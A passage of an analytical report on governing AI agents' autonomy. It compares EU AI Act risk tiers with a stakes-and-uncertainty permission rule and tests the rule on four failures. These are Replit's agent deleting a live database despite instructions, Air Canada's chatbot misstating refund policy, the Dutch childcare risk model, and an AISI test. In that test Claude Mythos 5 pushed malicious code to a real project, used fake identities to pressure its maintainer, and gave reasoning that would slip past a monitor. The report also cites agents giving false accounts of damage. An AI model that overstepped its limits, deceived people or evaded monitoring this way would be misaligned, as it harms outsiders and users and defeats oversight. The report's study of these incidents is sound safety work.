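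People also have a say through their elected representatives, who wrote the Act, and a parliament can reasonably claim to speak for more people than a panel can. But members of the European Parliament voted on AI in welfare generally. They never considered whether this office should treat a change of address as a sign of fraud, which is the kind of question claimants could usefully examine.

Keeping a person involved may at least make the process seem fairer. Safin and Balta cite a study in which people thought decisions fully delegated to AI were less fair than ones in which a person also took part, and trusted the responsible officials less as a result. This supports the requirement for a human decision, though claimants could feel fairly treated even by a caseworker who approves nearly everything the agent recommends.

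### Why regulators fix tiers in advance

Regulators have good reasons to use a fixed list, even though it looks crude beside the two ratings. One is predictability, since a provider has to classify its system before selling it, when nobody has yet seen how it performs in the customer's office. If the tier depended on later error rates or a panel's views, a company could spend years building a product without knowing which rules it had to meet.

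A list is also easier to enforce. An inspector can establish from a sales brochure that a system evaluates benefit claims. It is much harder to prove whether an office has correctly judged a conflict between itself and its claimants, especially when the office would save money by getting it wrong. The EU also relies on companies to classify their own systems, but they have to answer a narrower question and keep a record of the answer.

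The draft guidelines also prevent a provider from getting a lower tier by adding a person who approves everything or by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. Linked parts are classified by their combined purpose, and the guidelines explicitly apply this rule to agents that coordinate with one another. Rating a whole workflow before its individual tool calls follows the same principle.

The EU's classification also supports equal treatment. It has the same effect in every member state, so a claimant in Lisbon should get the same basic protection as one in Helsinki. Under the permission rule, a panel in one town might allow an agent to suspend payments while a panel in the next town refused. Such differences are easy to defend for pipe replacement, where towns may have different priorities, but harder to defend when people have the same legal right to a benefit.

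However, the list can miss uses that belong on it. The Commission reviews it every year and can add uses, but only under certain conditions and through a formal procedure. Amodio's complaint that the Act treats risks as knowable in advance is fair here. Missing entries are a reason to add other checks, but they don't make the existing entries less useful.

### One agent in several tiers

A general-purpose agent has no single purpose, which is the harder problem for fixed tiers. A caseworker might give the same agent all the jobs in the table in one morning. The second column is adapted from examples in the draft guidelines, on the assumption that each job has its own purpose-built system.

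| Request | Tier of a system built only for this | Likely permission under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Send an application to the right team | Not high-risk | Agent acts alone |
| Look up an applicant's age | Exempt, if the caseworker reviews it | Agent acts alone |
| Explain how the law applies to this applicant | High-risk | Sign-off |
| Recommend stopping a payment for suspected fraud | High-risk | Extended peer review |

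*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that it is hard to predict how people will use such an adaptable system. The draft guidelines therefore classify the system by how its provider presents it. If the provider markets it for a wide range of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the whole system counts as high-risk. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as a presumption that may set a high bar for providers, many of whom advertise their products for recruitment or public sector decisions. Terms of service that forbid such uses may not be enough to avoid this classification if the advertising promotes them.

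This prevents a provider from selling an agent for all uses while taking no responsibility for them. But an agent used only to forward applications could then be subject to all the duties that apply to one that recommends stopping payments. The extra burden may be tolerable, because the Act's oversight duty doesn't require a person to approve every action. Still, the tier won't help the office decide which of the four requests need more attention.

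The rules are harder to apply in the opposite case, where the provider clearly excludes benefit decisions but the office uses the agent for them anyway. Under the draft guidelines, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the provider's duties, including the technical documentation. That is sensible if the office deliberately sets up a new service, but it is less clear what should happen when one caseworker types an unusual request. The office could avoid the question by not giving the agent access to claimants' files unless it has approved the agent for benefit decisions.

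Nannini and colleagues recommend starting with an inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They argue that an agent's legal position depends on its field of work, its actions and whose rights they affect, more than on its internal design. For example, a customer service agent that processes refunds mainly has to disclose that it is an AI and protect personal data. The same agent becomes high-risk if the company also connects it to credit decisions.

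The same inventory would provide much of what an operator needs for the two ratings, so the office could do both jobs at once. It would look up the legal tier first and treat the duties as a minimum. Then it would rate each class of task. The ratings could add a claimants' review for stopping payments, but they could not remove a safeguard that the law requires. For drafting eligibility decisions, the ratings would add little, and the office could just follow the law.

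## Four AI failures tested against the framework

The permission rule is untested, but we can check whether it would have helped in four past failures: a coding agent that deleted a database, an airline chatbot that gave wrong advice about refunds, the risk-scoring model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and the security test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked strangers.

### The procedure

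Each case raises the same questions.

1. What did the operator know, or could it easily have found out, before the failure?
2. How would the task rate for stakes and uncertainty on that evidence?
3. What did the operator actually let the system do?
4. What would the permission rule have required?
5. Would that plausibly have prevented the harm?

Setting an agent's autonomy can go wrong at three points. The operator may rate a task as safer than the evidence suggests. The rule may assign an unsuitable permission even when the ratings are accurate. Finally, a suitable permission may go unenforced.

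Two of the systems were apparently not agents. Air Canada's chatbot answered questions, and the Dutch model scored applications for officials to examine. The rule still applies to them reasonably well because it concerns who checks a system's work before it affects anyone.

| Case | Stakes | Uncertainty | What the operator allowed | What the rule requires | Would that have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
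| Replit's coding agent | Medium | High | Access to a live database, with instructions not to change it | Extended peer review | No, but narrower access would have |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Medium | Medium | Refund advice without a careful check | Sign-off | Probably |
| Dutch benefits model | High | Medium | Choosing which families officials examined | Extended peer review | Some of it |
| AISI's security test | Medium | High | Open internet access, with safeguards off | Refusal in that form | Yes, if AISI had applied it in time |

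### Coding agents that destroy data

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, most of them from the issue pages of software projects. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm by an agent, 49 describe attacks shown to work, and 83 describe weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

Agents overwrote files in 44% of the incidents and working attacks, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The harm often spread beyond the project the agent was working on. In the cases where the report recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account of events in 11%. About 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, and 31% were easy to reverse.

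The researchers traced the causes to the model, the software that runs it and the user's review. Many reports have more than one cause.

| Cause | Reports (of 290) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The software around the model | 218 | It blocks one way of deleting a file, so the agent uses another |
| The model | 168 | It deletes files that the user asked it to archive |
| The user's review | 105 | The user has turned off approval prompts |

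Better sign-off would therefore address only part of the problem. Written instructions are also a weak safeguard. In 56 reports, the agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. Sometimes it had read the instruction and ignored it. In 28 reports, the instruction had disappeared when the software condensed the record of a long session to save space.

The best-known deletion took place in July 2025. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), an agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The user, software investor Jason Lemkin, had repeatedly told it not to make changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent said it could not restore them, but Lemkin later did.

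Lemkin had good reason to doubt the agent beforehand because he had repeated an instruction, which people don't usually do when the instruction is working. The stakes were medium because losing the records would be damaging, but everyone wanted to keep them. The uncertainty was high because the agent could run almost any command on live data.

For these ratings, the rule requires extended peer review, which is a poor answer. A panel of the people affected, including the executives in the database, could have told Lemkin only that they didn't want the agent to delete the database. The rule is at fault because it sends highly uncertain tasks to a panel even when everyone agrees on what would count as a mistake and the remedy is technical.

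Enforcement also failed. Lemkin had rightly decided that the agent should change nothing, but the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent kept its access to the database. Requiring approval for each command might have helped, because a command that deletes a database is easier to notice than most. Giving the agent a copy of the database to work on would have been much safer. Soon after the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the platform would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

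A more recent case shows the enforcement problem more clearly. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which covers 199 agent incidents, describes an assistant built on OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents. Its user had told it only to suggest which emails to delete. The assistant lost this instruction when it condensed its record of the session, and then deleted more than 200 emails. The user had in effect required sign-off, but the requirement was stored in the memory of the agent it was meant to restrain. An email tool with no delete function would have prevented the deletions.

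Of the 72 incidents in this collection that happened in ordinary use, 32 involved data loss, the most common harm. Human sign-off would probably help most with the 27 incidents in which an agent took a drastic step that a human process would have required someone to confirm. It would help less with another 25 in which the agent acted on the wrong system, file, recipient or amount, including the deletion of data belonging to the online course provider DataTalks.Club. Someone asked to approve deleting a database may see nothing wrong with the request if they assume it is the test database.

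### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes the chatbot's reply that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply also linked to a page on the same website that said the airline did not accept claims after travel.

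Moffatt booked two flights and applied for the lower fare six days after talking to the chatbot. Air Canada refused and offered a $200 coupon. It argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

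Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the decision doesn't show whether the chatbot picked from prepared answers or composed new ones, or what tests the airline had run. But the airline plainly knew its own refund policy and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it.

The stakes were medium. A wrong answer could lead grieving customers to spend hundreds of dollars they otherwise wouldn't have, and many customers might ask the same question. Customers and the airline want different things from a refund policy, but the chatbot only had to state the existing policy, and both needed that statement to be right. Without evidence that Air Canada had measured the chatbot's error rate on refund questions, the uncertainty was also at least medium.

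The rule therefore requires sign-off. If the chatbot used prepared answers, an employee could have compared each one with the policy page, and a contradiction about whether customers can claim after travelling is fairly easy to spot. If the chatbot wrote each reply itself, nobody could have approved them all, but the airline could have restricted it to quoting the policy page when customers asked about refunds.

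The expected-loss formula leads to the same conclusion. Suppose checking one prepared answer costs $20 and catches half of all errors. If a wrong answer would cost a single customer $650.88, the check is worthwhile when the answer has more than about a 6% chance of being wrong. If it would cost a hundred customers that much each, the threshold is about 0.06%.

That calculation counts the customers' losses. Air Canada paid only because Moffatt pursued the matter for more than a year, which few people would do for that amount. If the airline had counted only what it expected to pay out, checking the answers might have looked like a waste of money.

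An audit afterwards would have been too late for Moffatt, who booked the first flight on the day of the conversation, but it could have protected other customers. About three months after the conversation, an Air Canada representative admitted to the chatbot's "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

This was mainly a failure of rating, because Air Canada seems to have treated refund advice as routine. Human sign-off would probably have corrected the advice, though careful people make mistakes too. The tribunal itself made two errors in its calculations, each of which cost Moffatt $10. By its method, the damages should have been $670.88.

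### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of claiming childcare benefits fraudulently and demanded full repayment. The demands often came to tens of thousands of euros and drove families into severe hardship. From 2013, the administration also used a model that scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators had been whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, which was discriminatory and illegal.

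The stakes could have been rated high at the time. The administration wanted to recover money, parents wanted to keep benefits they believed they were owed, and a demand to repay several years of benefits could ruin a family. The uncertainty was at least medium, because counting successful appeals would have missed honest parents who gave up.

In practice, the model selected people for examination and an official handled the case after that. This resembles sign-off, but the rule would have required parents to review the system before the administration used it.

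Many parents had used and paid for childcare, but a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost them a whole year's benefit. In such a review, they could have explained that these were paperwork mistakes. They might also have asked why a parent's citizenship was used as an indicator of fraud. A panel with the power to set conditions could plausibly have had that indicator removed, and could have insisted that officials tell parents exactly what was missing from their files.

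But much of the harm came from other parts of the process. The false accusations began eight years before the administration introduced the model, and officials also investigated all the customers of particular childminding agencies. The demands for full repayment followed from a strict reading of the law that the highest administrative court upheld until 2019, so even a model that found every paperwork error correctly would have put families in debt. A panel would therefore have needed to rate the whole process, from the risk score to the demand for money, and not just the model.

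The administration probably would not have listened, either. In August 2017, the national ombudsman criticised its harsh treatment of 232 families in one investigation. Those families were a tiny fraction of the parents involved, but the criticism was a clear official warning, and the wider scandal did not become public until September 2018. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". It blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration, and the government resigned the following month.

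So outsiders had the information but couldn't stop the accusations. An extended peer review would have given them that power if the government had agreed to hold one, but it was eager to look tough on benefit fraud and had little reason to agree. The rule therefore gives the right answer for the model in this case, but the operators who most need to follow it may be the least willing.

### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

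AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven AI models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but Anthropic still regarded the behaviour as severe, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

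AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards because it wanted to see everything the models could do. Anthropic notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time. AISI expected the agents to use the internet to download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

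The evidence available before AISI's incident was mixed. Anthropic had published tests in which Mythos 5 behaved roughly like an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. But on July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked another company (discussed in the think tank CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot*, 2026). AISI's incident began four days later, which left very little time to redesign a test, though perhaps enough to pause one.

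The stakes were medium. An attack on strangers could be severe, but AISI wanted to avoid one as much as the strangers did. The uncertainty was high because a new and capable model had access to the whole internet, and AISI had not built real-time monitoring for the test.

The rule's refusal test comes before these ratings. Nobody representing the software's maintainer had agreed to an attack, so the rule would have prohibited the test as it was run. It would have allowed a version in which the agents could not reach outsiders, which would have prevented the incident. However, an assessor in early July might not have thought serious harm to outsiders plausible, and the refusal test would then have missed it. This was a failure of rating, because an old rating stayed in place after the models had changed.

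AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the incident in a simulation to see what additional information would have stopped the model. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding facts that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four such edits, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when they let it resume the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with 16 edits.

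They then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, so the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%. The section was in the model's summary. An operator would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, where it might work better, but would still be unwise to rely on the wording. The model's answers also differed from its actions, which suggests that questioning an agent about a task beforehand is a poor way to predict what it will do.

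Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%, although the two had looked similar in Anthropic's published tests. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue, so its rate might have been higher in longer runs. Newer Claude models tried to deliver the code in 1% of runs or fewer, but they suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment. When Mythos 5 gave up, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, which is a good argument for adding such obstacles.

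An extended peer review might have helped, because a volunteer maintainer on the panel would probably have known that attackers target volunteer maintainers. The malicious code discovered in 2024 in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, was planted after a long campaign that included pressure on its overworked maintainer. In AISI's case, the maintainer did review the agent's work, but without having agreed to take part. AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

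AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening control of internet access, introducing live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests. All three changes are technical or procedural, and none involves consulting outsiders. They seem right for this case, since nobody disagreed about whether AISI's agents should attack strangers.

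### Containment instead of review

The most reliable remedies for the Replit deletion and AISI's incident were technical, such as a backup or a restricted network. Rating uncertainty and stakes does not identify these remedies, and the ratings reflect them only after somebody has thought of them.

Before rating a task, the operator should therefore give the agent the narrowest access that will do the job. This small change would fix the rule's odd result in the Replit case. An agent that can only alter a copy of the database, while a person decides what to transfer to the live one, no longer needs a panel of executives. It might need sign-off, or only an audit.

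*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tests a more general version of this idea with YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes separately from the user's real files until the user accepts them. It also saves the state of the files after each command and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can undo its own mistakes. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other three, they mistook the side effects for part of the task, but the user could still reject the changes at the end. Agents succeeded on 99% of 112 routine tasks, the same rate as without YoloFS, and users had to respond to fewer prompts.

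These are small tests by YoloFS's own designers, but the approach makes good use of people's attention. The user reviews the changes to the files once instead of guessing the effects of a hundred commands. A later review can't undo the leak of a secret, so YoloFS blocks access to secrets until the user gives permission.

Technical limits can also fail. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), one researcher's analysis of public incidents with coding agents, includes three in which a hard limit failed. In one, a schedule capped at 17 runs started 116, according to the user's own audit of the logs. Users can also remove limits themselves. In one of the 290 reports, a user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

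Monitoring that relies on an agent's own reasoning can fail when that reasoning is wrong. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by wrongly stating that the targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in a similar incident at Anthropic, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly, which is a sensible standard for any agent with powerful tools.

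Containment would have done little for the Dutch parents. The tax administration's model did what its operator wanted, using data it had been given. It would have produced the same scores on a sealed server with perfect backups, and officials would have sent out the same demands. Air Canada's chatbot didn't break through any barrier either. Containment works best when people agree on what must not happen and can turn that into a limit on the agent's tools.

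### Limits of the test

Anyone who rates these four tasks today already knows how they turned out, which tends to push the ratings up. AISI's experts had considered a similar question and accepted the risk, so rating the uncertainty of its test as high may reflect hindsight. The Dutch rating is less open to this doubt because the conflict between the administration and the parents was obvious from the start. A fairer test would give raters descriptions written before the outcomes were known, mixed with descriptions of tasks that went well.

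A sample of failures also can't show how often the rule would have delayed harmless work. Suppose an operator's agents do 10,000 tasks, 10 of which cause serious harm, and the rule delays 9 of those 10 along with 2,000 harmless ones. A study of only the failures would show that the rule caught 90% of them, but not that it delayed about 222 harmless tasks for each harmful one it caught.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* contains a real example of the same effect. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as the reviewing model, the project's checks rejected all 8 faulty builds, but also 11 of the 18 sound ones.

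AISI's experience gives some idea of the downsides of caution. AISI found no unsanctioned action in 112 of its 122 runs, and a rule that stopped the whole exercise would have stopped those runs too. Its later pause of about two months was probably worthwhile, but it also carried risks, because AISI exists to find dangerous capabilities early.

The cases are not a representative sample either. They are famous partly because they were bad, and the 290 reports come mostly from people annoyed enough to post about an agent, so neither shows how often agents fail. *The Agent Incident Registry* is broader, with 487 records, and separates events that did real damage from demonstrations that damage was possible, but it too covers only what people disclosed.

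*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that fields such as aviation and healthcare record near misses as well as accidents. Near misses would be especially useful for judging the permission rule, because they would include cases where sign-off worked. If a manager stops an agent from sending a faulty boil-water notice, the event will never appear in a list of disasters.

The best test would be to use the rule on new tasks. An operator could rate each task before it starts, apply the rule to a random half, and record the failures, near misses and delays in both halves. If one task in 1,000 caused a serious failure without the rule, the operator would need about 47,000 tasks in each half to have a good chance of detecting that the rule had cut the rate by half. A large company's coding agents might get through that many in a few months. But a town ranks its lead pipes only once, so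 the rule's most distinctive requirement, review by the people affected, is the hardest to test this way.
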